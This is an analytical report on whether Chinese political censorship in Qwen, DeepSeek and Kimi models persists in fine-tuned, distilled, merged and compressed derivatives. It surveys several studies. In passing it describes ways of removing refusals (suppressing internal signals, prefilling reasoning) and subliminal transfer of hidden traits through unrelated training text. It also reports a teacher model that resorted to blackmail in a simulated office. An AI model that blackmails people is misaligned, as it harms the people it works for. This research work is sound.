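Continued pretraining, often on billions of words of ordinary text, is the training most likely to change a model's factual knowledge. A large Japanese corpus will include some text about Chinese politics, since Ito and Takaguchi list Wikipedia among the usual sources. Such text could supply missing facts and weaken a political slant, at least in Japanese. Because it contains few refusals, it may also weaken the model's trained behavior as an assistant, including its refusals.

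Developers often restore those habits afterwards, which can bring a control back. One cheap method is to add the effect of the parent's post-training to the new model:

new assistant = retrained base model + (parent's assistant − parent's base model)

The difference in brackets contains everything that post-training changed in the parent's weights, including any changes that concern Chinese politics.

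Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers. It changes how the model responds more than what information it contains, so it is more likely to disrupt refusals than to correct a false account of history.

Adapters restrict how far training can change a model. The developer freezes the parent's weights and trains a small set of extra ones. In the most common type, LoRA, a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, and a typical rank-16 adapter for it holds 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many. Removing the adapter restores the parent exactly. An adapter usually disturbs unrelated behaviour less than full training on the same examples, though even a small change can weaken refusals if it affects the signal that triggers them.

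### Four Japanese derivatives of Qwen

Ito and Takaguchi provide the most useful figures on commercial derivatives. They put their 300 Chinese-language questions to four Japanese derivatives as well as to the Chinese and Llama models. They did not name the four derivatives, which came from three companies and were all Qwen models further pretrained on Japanese text. The researchers limited each answer to 100 tokens (words or word fragments).

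The share of answers that their word list counted as refusals or reservations (hedged answers) was:

| Family | Result for each model (per cent) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.8B: 33; 7B: 64; 14B: 64.7; 1.5 7B: 62.3; 1.5 14B: 67; 2 7B: 59.3; 2.5 3B: 29.7; 2.5 14B: 62.7; 2.5 32B: 44.7 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek | 7B: 65.7; V2 Lite: 34.3 | 50.0 |
| Aquila 2 | 7B: 38.3; 34B: 17.7 | 28.0 |
| Baichuan | 7B: 0; 13B: 34.7; 2 7B: 5; 2 13B: 8.7 | 12.1 |
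| Japanese derivatives | A: 0; B: 0; C: 11; D: 35.7 | 11.7 |
| Llama | 7B: 0.3; 13B: 0; 2 7B: 1.3; 2 13B: 21.3 | 5.8 |

The average for all 17 Chinese models was 40.7 per cent. With Llama as the control, the retained share is:

(11.7 − 5.8) / (40.7 − 5.8) = 5.9 / 34.9 ≈ 17 per cent

This figure describes none of the four derivatives well. A and B showed no refusals or reservations, while D had them in more than a third of its answers. With 300 questions per model, chance can't explain differences that large. But four models are too few to estimate an average for Japanese derivatives, and another four could easily give a very different result.

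The 17 per cent also depends on the comparison groups. The Chinese average includes Baichuan models, which refused little, and none of these derivatives is based on them. Using only the Qwen average lowers the retained share to 12 per cent. Most of the Llama average comes from one cautious model, Llama 2 13B, and leaving that out as well raises the share to 21 per cent.

It would be better to compare each derivative with its own parent, but the four models are anonymous. Three of the Qwen models in the test, which scored 44.7, 64 and 64.7 per cent, are also parents of Japanese derivatives in Ito and Takaguchi's wider list. If D came from one of those three, it kept between about half and three-quarters of its parent's excess. C would have kept roughly a tenth on the same assumption.

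A score of zero does not prove that a control has been removed. Baichuan 7B scored zero although it is Chinese, and so did Llama 13B, whose answers were not always relevant to the question. A model that keeps writing without properly answering will rarely produce a refusal phrase. Ito and Takaguchi also read individual answers and report that two of the derivatives had lost much of their political character. This suggests a real reduction, but they give no counts.

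The word list also misses steered answers, which the other two derivatives, C and D, both gave. When asked how to organise "divisive actions" within Taiwan's democratic movement, C replied that Taiwan is "an inseparable part of China" and cited the Chinese constitution. When asked how to use false information to win support for Uyghur independence, D called the independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Many models would decline to help spread false information, but D's reason matches the Chinese government's position. Neither translated answer contains a phrase from the list, so both probably counted as ordinary answers.

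This test was only in Chinese, but Japanese customers mostly write in Japanese, the language of the new training, and may see less of the original behaviour than the test did. The 100-token limit probably hid few refusals, since these usually come at the start of a response, but it cut off any slant that appeared later. The questions also left out Tiananmen, the subject that Qwen3-8B refused most consistently in Frank's test, so they may have missed the refusals most likely to survive fine-tuning.

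Ito and Takaguchi could not establish why two derivatives lost their refusals and D did not. Continued pretraining on Japanese text can't be the whole explanation, because all four models had it. The models may have started from different versions of Qwen, or their developers may have turned them into assistants in different ways. The list of 19 Japanese models gives a parent for each, but only one entry, from the company ABEJA, explicitly names an "Instruct" version of Qwen, one already trained as an assistant.

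### Regional assistants in their own languages

Colville, Yang and colleagues, in *Guided Intelligence*, tested derivatives in some of the languages their users speak. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded the report, but the authors, from the Taipei-based China Media Project, are responsible for its findings. They distinguish "hard propaganda", short answers full of official slogans, from "soft propaganda", ordinary-looking answers that select or phrase facts to favour Beijing. The main derivatives they tested were:

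| Derivative | Parent | Languages reported | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABEJA (Japan) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Japanese | Official line on Xinjiang, religion and China's reputation |
| NurAI (Malaysia) | DeepSeek V3 | English, Malay, Indonesian, Chinese | Official line on many subjects, varying by language |
| SEA-LION v4 (Singapore) | Qwen3-32B | Several, not named | Official line in some languages only |
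| K2-Think (United Arab Emirates) | Qwen2.5 | English, Arabic | Defensive about abuses by the Emirates |
| Bespoke Labs models (United States) | Qwen and DeepSeek | Not stated | Official line in most of the models |

ABEJA's model is the clearest evidence of inheritance. Colville and colleagues asked it three times in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang. Each time, it briefly listed the allegations and added the Chinese government's denials, and at one point it answered in Chinese. In one answer, it wrote that Alibaba Cloud had developed it and that it was "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". The mention of Alibaba Cloud almost certainly comes from Alibaba's post-training, so at least part of that training survived ABEJA's own training.

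The wording of a question could also change the answer. When a question used the Japanese name for the Senkaku Islands, ABEJA's model acknowledged that Japan occupies them. When the question also included the Chinese name, Diaoyu, the model claimed that they had been Chinese since ancient times. ABEJA's training may have changed how the model responds to one name and not the other, or Qwen may already have treated the two names differently. Asking Qwen the same questions in Japanese would help settle this, but Colville and colleagues report its answers only in other languages. In English, Qwen discussed Tiananmen but followed the official line on religious freedom, as ABEJA's model did.

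The report shows that official positions can survive in a derivative, but it gives no rates for the derivatives and no results from an unrelated control model, such as a Japanese assistant built on Llama. The researchers repeated a question three times only when they had doubts about the first answer. Even if a model gives the official account in all three runs, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its true rate is 44 to 100 per cent.

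They also conclude that none of the ten companies whose models they tested, including the original Chinese developers, was "completely free" of Chinese information guidance. That standard is demanding because a single soft-propaganda answer is enough to fail it, and some American models would fail it too.

NurAI is harder to interpret. Its Malaysian developer, Zetrix, built it with help from DeepSeek engineers and markets it as an assistant that follows Islamic law. Its weights are not public, so Colville and colleagues had to use the hosted service. Some answers cited Indonesian newspapers that have agreements with Chinese state media, so the slant may have come partly from those sources rather than from DeepSeek's weights. When asked in Malay about supporting Taiwan's democracy, NurAI answered that this went against an "Islamic perspective" that recognises the One-China principle. The original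 DeepSeek model is unlikely to have used that argument, so the new training or instructions seem to have adapted the official Chinese position for a different audience.

When Colville and colleagues asked NurAI in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", it gave a balanced answer. When they mistyped "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had always belonged to China. They think the typo made the model fall back on DeepSeek's training, but chance could also explain the difference. If NurAI gave the Chinese government's answer half the time regardless of spelling, a single pair of questions would produce this result a quarter of the time. Asking both versions many times would show whether the typo matters.

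SEA-LION would be a better test of extensive retraining. Alibaba Cloud says in *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 tops the SEA-HELM leaderboard* (2025) that Qwen3-32B received further training on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. If official accounts remained in some languages even after that, there is little reason to expect modest fine-tuning to remove them. But Colville and colleagues give the result in one sentence, without naming the languages or quoting an answer. They also tested a compressed 8-bit copy, which may not behave exactly like the original.

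The China Media Project also examined Sunflower, an assistant for Ugandan languages developed by the non-profit Sunbird AI and the Ugandan government. The developers' paper, *Sunflower* (2026), describes two versions based on Qwen 3, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The project asked each question three times in Luganda. The answers on Taiwanese history were balanced, but others described China as a democracy with its own characteristics and avoided criticism of its human rights record. Alibaba probably did little or no political training in Luganda, so these answers suggest that a slant learned in other languages can carry over into a language that a developer adds later.

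The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, cites the Sunflower results when arguing that political controls can survive local fine-tuning. Its article relies on the China Media Project's work and adds no independent evidence.

### Local politics in the new training

Fine-tuning can also change how a model discusses the politics of the country it is adapted for. Ugandan members of parliament, who can set their own salaries, are among the best paid in the world. According to China Media Project, Qwen readily describes their pay as controversial, but Sunflower attributed it to hard work and the need to attract talent. Sunflower can't have inherited this defence directly from Qwen, which does not give it. The answer may come from Ugandan text in the fine-tuning data, or from a broader tendency to defend governments, which Qwen shows more when the subject is China.

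K2-Think shows a similar pattern. When asked in English about abuses in prisons run by the United Arab Emirates in Yemen, it gave the facts. In Arabic, it called the same information unreliable and repeated the Emirati government's denial. Colville and colleagues note the similarity to Chinese official rhetoric, but many governments use such language, and the model could have learned it from Arabic news text. They also point to Indian models built on DeepSeek that refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. A derivative can therefore keep its base model's positions on China while learning new ones about another country.

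### A fine-tune with little sign of the controls

An informal test from June 2024 suggests that general-purpose fine-tuning can remove most of Qwen's controls. For *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, Leonard Lin collected about 95 questions that Qwen2-7B-Instruct reliably refused. Lin also wrote a smaller set of similar questions about subjects outside China, which the model answered. According to Willison (2024), Lin then tried some of the Dolphin models, which are fine-tunes of Qwen 2, and found little or no sign of the same behaviour.

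The result fits the zero scores for derivatives A and B, but it does not show that the controls disappear under ordinary fine-tuning. Dolphin's makers promote their models as uncensored and filter refusals out of the training examples. Training on those examples therefore discourages refusals in general, even if none concerns China. Lin chose questions that the parent model refused, so the test also provides less evidence about steered answers.

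### Products without a political test

Some widely used derivatives have no known political test, including Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor. After users found references to Kimi in the product, Moonshot confirmed that Composer 2 is built on its Kimi K2.5 model (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cursor had added continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model went into the base model (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026).

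That proportion is weak evidence of how much of Kimi's political behaviour remains. Even extensive training on code could leave answers about Taiwan almost unchanged if the two depend on largely separate weights. Evidence about the parent model is mixed. CAISI tested a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found that its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese government talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. But in Ko's test, Kimi K2.5 itself passed only one of ten English prompts about Taiwan. The most relevant test for a coding product would be to run CrowdStrike's requests involving politically sensitive clients on both Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5.

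AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes a newer version of SEA-LION than the one Colville and colleagues tested, built from a different model, Qwen3.6-27B. Its developers trained it in English and Southeast Asian languages, partly by matching another model's word probabilities and partly by merging the weights of several models. Merging could have restored some of Qwen3.6-27B's behaviour if that model's original weights were included. No political test of this version is known, and the results for version 4 may not apply to it.

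The Japanese retailer Rakuten did not say which model its Rakuten AI 3.0 came from. Users found DeepSeek V3 named in a configuration file in the release, according to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site. No political test of this model is known either. Rakuten developed it under a programme supported by Japan's economy ministry. Some Qwen derivatives in the same programme count as "domestic base models", a label that Ito and Takaguchi say should be treated with caution.

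Developers also have reasons to retrain Chinese models as little as possible. Retraining is expensive, and Colville and colleagues argue that European law also discourages it. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that provides a model has stricter duties than one that only deploys it, and substantial retraining can turn a deployer into a provider. Colville and colleagues recommend requiring companies to disclose which model a product builds on, which would also let researchers compare a derivative with the right parent model.

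## Models trained on a Chinese model's output

Distillation lets a developer learn from a Chinese model without using its weights, because the student trains only on the teacher's answers. If the student then repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan, there are three possible sources:

- The training text contained political answers, and the student copied them.
- The training text covered other subjects, such as mathematics, but still passed on something of the teacher's general behaviour.
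- The student already had the tendency, because its own starting weights came from a Chinese developer.

Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by testing only the finished student. They also need to know what the training text contained and how the student answered before training.

Some of a student model's censorship may come from its own weights rather than from the teacher's output. Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, considered Qwen3.5-9B-Base as a student but found that it already censored a good deal before any training on a teacher's output. It also identified itself as Qwen unusually often for a base model, and Conmy suspects that the later stages of its pretraining included some assistant conversations. A company that starts from this base model to avoid Alibaba's post-training may therefore inherit some effects of that post-training anyway.

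### How unrelated text can carry a trait

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write only number sequences. A student model trained on those sequences acquired the trait, even after the researchers had filtered out any reference to it. They called this subliminal learning. It worked when the teacher and student came from the same starting model, and seems to fail between fundamentally different models.

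A short calculation shows why the shared start matters. Suppose that both models start from the same weights, and that the teacher's trait comes from a small change δ in them. On a prompt x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about J(x)δ, where J(x) is a table of how much each output number changes as each weight changes. If training reduces the squared difference between the two outputs, one step changes the student's weights by:

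Δθ = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) δ

As before, η is the step size, and ᵀ means that the table's rows and columns change places. Multiplying this change by δ, weight by weight, and adding up the results gives:

δ · Δθ = η |J(x)δ|²

The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative. Whatever the prompt, the step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's and usually moves them closer. This applies to the weights as a whole, not to every behaviour, so a particular trait may still fail to transfer. If the student starts from different weights, δ no longer describes the difference between the models, so the argument gives no reason to expect a transfer.

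Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much gets through. They weakened the refusals of two models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, by suppressing the internal signal for harmful requests. Each weakened model answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained an unweakened copy on the answers. A control student learned from the ordinary model's answers to the same prompts. The researchers then gave every model 100 harmful requests and calculated:

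transfer ratio = (student's compliance − control student's compliance) / (weakened teacher's compliance − ordinary teacher's compliance)

A ratio of 0 means that the student took on none of the teacher's change, and 1 means that it took on all of it. The compliance rates, in per cent, were:

| Strength of weakening | Llama 2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 student | Llama 2 ratio | Qwen2.5 ratio |
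|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 12 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 59 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 83 | 25 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 92 | 33 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Llama 2 changed little until its teacher had lost almost all its refusals, while Qwen2.5 picked up about a third of its teacher's change even at moderate strengths. Developers therefore have more reason to expect hidden transfer when they train one Qwen model on another's output than when they train an American model on it.

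But the experiment measured the loss of refusals, and a student may not gain political refusals as easily. Fine-tuning on slightly disturbed text might also weaken refusals, no matter what disturbed it. Konig and colleagues suggest checking this by suppressing random signals of the same size.

The training method may matter too. In ordinary distillation, the student is trained only on the words the teacher generated. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the text and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. Those probabilities contain far more information about the teacher than a single chosen word. However, both models have to divide text into the same tokens, which is easiest when they belong to the same model family.

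### How R1dacted chose its prompts

Naseh and colleagues ran the largest test of a censored model and models trained on its output. They first examined 1,156 existing prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83 per cent of them, because many asked for something harmful, so a refusal did not necessarily indicate political control.

The researchers built their own set instead. They used the China Digital Times archive to collect 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, and used ChatGPT to reduce a list of sensitive keywords to 96 subjects. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions on these subjects. The researchers also looked for questions people had asked about the subjects in two collections of posts from Twitter and Reddit, each with about 85 million entries.

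The dataset contains 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and that none of o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B treated as harmful. About 45 per cent came from Reddit, 45 per cent from Twitter and 10 per cent from GPT-4o. International affairs involving China are the most common subject, and many other prompts concern Taiwan or the Communist Party. Tiananmen is the most common historical event and Xi Jinping the most common person.

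To get a censorship rate that did not depend on this selection, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of the 96 subjects. In English, R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 subjects, and more than 90 per cent on 86. The lowest rates were 67 per cent for the Great Leap Forward, 73 per cent for a category combining smog with the Lei Yang case, and 77 per cent for the Dalai Lama. When the researchers translated the original prompts, R1 censored 99.6 per cent of them in Chinese, 81 per cent in Korean and 61 per cent in Farsi.

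DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek used to make R1, censored far fewer of the original prompts than R1 did. It gave canned favourable answers to 1,296 (12.9 per cent) and refused 48 (0.5 per cent), most of which were about Tiananmen. Even allowing for how the prompts were selected, most of R1's censorship on them probably came from training that V3 had not received.

### Results for R1's six students

DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples and released them with R1. Four started from Qwen and two from Llama. Naseh and colleagues gave each the same 10,030 prompts. They counted stock answers and refusals that came without any reasoning, as R1's did, and separately counted those that followed some reasoning. The rates, in per cent, were:

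| Student | No reasoning | After some reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Qwen, 14B | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen, 32B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Llama, 8B | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama, 70B | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The totals are only 15 to 30 prompts per model, so neither size nor family made a practical difference. Most of the cases that followed some reasoning were about Tiananmen. In one, the student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 and then gave R1's usual refusal word for word. A student is unlikely to produce that sentence by chance, so a few political refusals probably got into the 800,000 examples. Naseh and colleagues consider this plausible but did not establish it.

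R1's tendency to skip its reasoning may explain why the students picked up so little of its censorship. A developer collecting examples of good reasoning would tend to discard answers that contain none. R1 also censors much less once it starts to reason. When Naseh and colleagues inserted the opening words of its usual reasoning, repeating them if necessary, R1 gave full answers to 97.9 per cent of the prompts. If the training data included political questions that R1 had answered with reasoning, the students could therefore have learned to answer such questions too.

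The students can still give slanted answers despite the near-zero rates. Naseh and colleagues tested them in English and looked for refusals and stock answers, so they could have missed slanted answers that looked ordinary. Frank's human coders found official framing in most of the 7B student's Chinese-language answers. That slant may come from Qwen rather than R1, because this student started from Qwen, and the coders found official framing even more often in Qwen2.5-7B. Giving the same Chinese prompts to the 8B student, which started from Llama, would help separate R1's influence from Qwen's.

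CrowdStrike's unquantified finding about the code of one Llama student is another reason not to treat these students as clean.

### A handful of censored answers

Naseh and colleagues also tested how many political answers a student must be trained on to pick up R1's censorship. They added up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture, and then asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan.

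With ten added answers, about 1 per cent of the training set, the student censored 82 per cent of the questions, and with 30 it censored 95.5 per cent. Choosing the ten to cover different aspects of Taiwan raised the rate only slightly, to 84.5 per cent. Replacing them with one repeated refusal raised it to 98.5 per cent, presumably because one repeated sentence is easier to learn than ten different ones.

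The student also began to censor other Chinese subjects, and it more often skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions. A developer who checked only its mathematics and science scores would probably miss the censorship, because those scores changed little. With 30 added answers, the student solved 81.2 per cent of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 84.6 per cent with none, and it did slightly better on a science test.

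The choice of student model limits how widely this result applies. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already leans towards Beijing's positions, so the ten examples may have brought out a tendency from Alibaba's training, and Llama might need more examples.

### CTGT's test with financial text

CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, tested whether one model could pass censorship to another through training text that contained no Chinese politics. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They ran DeepSeek from its weights to avoid any filter on the hosted service.

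Gorlla, posting as cgorlla on the forum Hacker News, explained the method in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. The method finds the point where the student makes a mistake, inserts a hint there, and trains the student on a corrected continuation. DeepSeek wrote the continuation in one version and GPT-OSS wrote its own in the control, so any difference between the two students should come from DeepSeek's text.

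The company published its political test as LineageEval, a set of 152 paired prompts. Half concern standard political subjects, such as Taiwan, which is paired with Kosovo. The other half concern politically significant economic events, such as the frozen deposits at village banks in Henan, which are paired with the losses Cyprus imposed on bank depositors. Four judge models, from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored every answer from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely with 96 human scores (r = 0.948).

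DeepSeek attributed the famine during the Great Leap Forward to the weather and poor management of agriculture, and declined to give a death toll. For the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine, it named Stalin and forced collectivisation and gave a death toll of three to five million. The student model trained on DeepSeek's text openly described the causes of the Chinese famine, including the People's Communes and inflated grain quotas.

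The average scores on the 76 political pairs, where a higher score means more censorship, were:

| Model | China prompts | Matched prompts | Gap | Pairs scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.2 | 25.8 | 45.5 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, self-taught | 15.5 | 15.2 | 0.3 | 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by DeepSeek | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 | 73 |

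With the untrained GPT-OSS as the control, the share of DeepSeek's excess gap that the student acquired is:

(−1.4 − 0.4) / (45.5 − 0.4) ≈ −4 per cent

The student shows no sign of the teacher's control, and Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the student and the untrained model.

Across all 152 pairs, DeepSeek's gap was 32.0 points and the three GPT-OSS models' gaps were 2.6 to 3.9 points. From these averages, the gap on the economic pairs works out to about 19 points for DeepSeek and 7 for the GPT-OSS models. Because the GPT-OSS models also have a gap on the economic pairs, some of DeepSeek's may come from the questions themselves, for example if Chinese financial events are less well documented in English.

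### The objection that finance can't carry censorship

Several readers on Hacker News thought the result was obvious. They argued that a student trained only to price options and calculate returns has no opportunity to learn about Tiananmen. cgorlla replied that the team had expected this outcome but wanted data from a realistic business case, because the debate in Washington had little evidence to draw on. Another reply, apparently from Mamidanna, added that the team had deliberately excluded political text. If the training text had contained political questions, the reply explained, the student could have copied the answers, and the test could not have shown whether hidden transfer had occurred.

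That is a good answer to the objection as stated, but the small training set is a more serious problem. A passage from CTGT's article quoted in the discussion lists 176 on-policy examples and 181 completions. Konig and colleagues used up to 1,000 prompts, and their student shared its teacher's starting weights. CTGT's student trained on its own output also did as well on financial reasoning as the one trained on DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek's text may have changed the student very little in any respect. The fact that censorship did not transfer under these conditions is weak evidence about whether it would transfer when a company trains a model on hundreds of thousands of DeepSeek's answers.

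The headline of Albergotti (2026), *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, overstates the result. CTGT did not undo any censorship, because GPT-OSS had none of DeepSeek's to begin with. Albergotti reports that the findings undercut a major concern of the US government, though he notes that they cover one pair of models and don't identify a mechanism. The result is also no reassurance for companies that build on Chinese weights, as Cursor did with Kimi. CTGT plans to repeat the test with a Chinese teacher and a student based on a Chinese model such as Qwen, where hidden transfer is more likely.

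Censorship transferred easily to the student model in R1dacted's Taiwan experiment but not at all in CTGT's. The training data may explain the difference, because the Taiwan student was trained on censored answers about Taiwan, while CTGT's student was given none about China. The Taiwan student also started as a Chinese assistant and CTGT's as an American one. R1's own students fit the training-data explanation too, provided that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contained few censored answers, as the near-zero rates suggest.

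### Qwen's denials in a Llama student

Conmy's own experiment is harder to reconcile with CTGT's. He used Qwen3.5-9B to answer about 20,000 ordinary prompts and trained Meta's Llama 3.2 3B base model on the answers. He then asked the trained Llama model the 90 questions about China that Casademunt and colleagues had compiled, and used a judge model to measure the share of documented facts that its answers denied.

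Qwen, the teacher, denied about 44 per cent of the facts. Llama denied about 1 per cent before it was trained on Qwen's output and about 35 per cent afterwards, so training closed roughly four-fifths of the gap between the two models. Removing answers about China made no difference, because a classifier found only four among the 20,000.

The comparison with the untrained Llama probably overstates the transfer. A base model hardly answers questions the way an assistant does, and a small model that has just learned to answer confidently will get some facts wrong regardless of which model's answers it learned from. A better control would be the same Llama trained on an honest teacher model's answers to the same prompts.

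If the transfer is real, subliminal learning in the original sense is an unlikely cause, because Qwen and Llama do not share starting weights. Follow-up work by Casademunt and de la Fuente, which Conmy mentions, suggests that answers about politics in general may cause the transfer. For instance, Qwen might be deferential toward any government, and the student might apply this to China. Filtering by country would not catch such answers, and financial text would contain few of them.

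Conmy also used about a hundred times as many examples as CTGT, on a much wider range of subjects. His student was a base model, which had to learn its whole way of answering from Qwen, while CTGT's student had already been trained as an assistant.

In the same project, other traits passed unevenly between model families. In one experiment, students taught by a Google model became more likely to express distress. In another, the teacher almost always resorted to blackmail in a simulated office. Training on its output raised an Nvidia model's blackmail rate from about 5 to 26 per cent but left a Qwen base model's near zero. A result for one pair of models may therefore not hold for another, even with the same teacher.

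Conmy also reduced the denials by adding 660 questions about China, answered by Google's Gemma 3, to the training data. The student then denied about 5 per cent of the facts, compared with 48 per cent when Qwen answered the same questions. A developer could therefore use a Chinese teacher model for ordinary tasks and another model for questions about China, which seems to work better than deleting the Chinese model's answers to those questions.

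The design of *Imprinting* (2026) could help settle whether a student model picks up political controls from a teacher's text on unrelated subjects. *Imprinting* gives the same science and mathematics questions to several versions of a teacher, including one that is more willing to accept harmful requests and one that is less willing. It keeps only the questions that every version can answer correctly, and trains a separate student on each version's answers. If the teachers were an ordinary Qwen model and a copy without its political controls, those controls would be the main source of difference between the students' training texts.

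### A Qwen model that called itself Claude

Chinese models can also be trained on an American model's output. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on answers that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had written to about 1,000 everyday questions, after removing anything that named a model or an AI company. When the fine-tuned model was asked about its identity, 40 per cent of its answers said it was Claude, compared with 4 per cent after training on answers written by people.

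The researchers think the model recognised Claude's style from recent pretraining data, which contains a lot of text by and about Claude. When they rewrote the answers in crude "caveman" English, the effect almost disappeared in two of the three models they tested.

The Claude-trained Qwen adopted Claude's name but not its political answers. The researchers asked 20 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects, five times each. Claude almost never asserted Beijing's position. The Claude-trained Qwen asserted it much more often, and described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China all five times. The training text was short and contained nothing that contradicted what Alibaba had taught the model about Taiwan, so the original control survived.

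This was a single training run, and the model called itself Claude less than half the time. But the result is a reason not to infer a model's politics from who it says made it. Training on a thousand ordinary answers can teach a model to use an American name while its answers about China still come from the original weights.

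## Models altered to remove the controls

Developers who want to remove a Chinese model's political controls can train it on factual answers or edit its weights directly. The two methods have different limits.

### Training on answers and editing weights

Training on factual answers can supply facts that were missing from the pretraining data, and it can train the model to describe an official position without endorsing it. The result depends on which topics the examples cover, so examples about Tiananmen and Taiwan may do little to improve answers about frozen bank deposits in Henan.

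To edit the weights, a developer finds an internal signal linked to censorship and reduces its influence on the output. This is usually cheaper than further training and may affect subjects that nobody thought to list, but it can't add facts the model never learned. It can also damage what the model knows. When Frank suppressed the political signal in Qwen3-8B, the model described the wrong historical events.

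Either method can change more than the developer intends. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Zhicheng Lin (2026) argues that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not a removable filter around a neutral core. He advises developers to check for lost abilities and shifts in values after any such training.

### Why steered answers can remain

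Suppose a model is asked 100 sensitive questions. It refuses 40, gives the official account for 45 and answers 15 accurately. A developer then removes every refusal. If the model answers those 40 questions in the same proportions as the other 60, it gives the official account for 30 and answers 10 accurately. The refusal rate falls from 40 per cent to zero, but the share of questions that get the official account rises from 45 to 75 per cent.

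The real split could be better or worse than this. Removing refusals has the least effect on models that already seldom refuse, such as the two Qwen3.5 models Frank tested.

### R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1

The American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, an altered version of DeepSeek-R1, in February 2025. According to its announcement, experts identified about 300 subjects that China censors, and the company collected roughly 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, with factual answers, to train the model. Perplexity tested the model on a fixed set of more than 1,000 questions and reported that the censorship was gone and that the model reasoned as well as R1.

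Microsoft released its own version, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025. According to the model card, Microsoft trained it on about 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects where R1 was reportedly biased, and 110,000 examples on safety and appropriate refusals from the public Tulu 3 training set. Microsoft reported that the model responded to 99.3 per cent of questions on blocked subjects, about the same as R1 1776. This figure does not measure whether the answers were accurate.

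Microsoft reported that its own model, MAI-DS-R1, roughly matched R1 on general benchmarks and produced less harmful content than R1 or R1 1776. It also reported that R1 1776 had become clearly worse at a multilingual mathematics test. If the results are right, a developer can remove political refusals without weakening ordinary safety, at least when the training includes safety examples. The results also suggest that Perplexity's own tests missed this decline.

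### A compressed copy that refused again

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found a different problem with R1 1776. They studied its 70-billion-parameter version, which is based on the larger of the two Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, rather than on the full R1.

The researchers wrote a program that searches for refusals instead of asking a fixed list of questions. It prompts the model to name sensitive subjects, tests each with six requests, and records a subject if the model fails to handle at least half of them. It then uses each recorded subject to find others. The researchers checked the program on Tulu-3-8B, whose safety training data is public. It found 30 of the 36 kinds of request that the model had been trained to decline, compared with 28 when they asked the model for a list. On DeepSeek's 70B model,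 the program found many refusals on Chinese politics, while asking for a list revealed none.

The program found no refusals on Chinese politics in the full-precision R1 1776. In a copy compressed to 8 bits per weight, it found refusals in ten groups of subjects, including Taiwan, human rights and COVID-19. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full-precision model described the protests and the crackdown, while the compressed copy skipped its reasoning and began with R1's stock refusal.

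Good evidence supports this result. Rager and colleagues saw similar refusals on Perplexity's own service, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service was running a compressed version, although the company had evaluated the uncompressed one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

The size of the effect is less clear, because the comparison counts groups of subjects, not the share of answers refused. For example, the program found refusals across Chinese political subjects in DeepSeek's unaltered 70B model, but Naseh and colleagues found that the model censored only 0.15 per cent of their English prompts. A search for refusals can find rare ones that hardly affect the overall rate, though that may not fully explain such a large difference.

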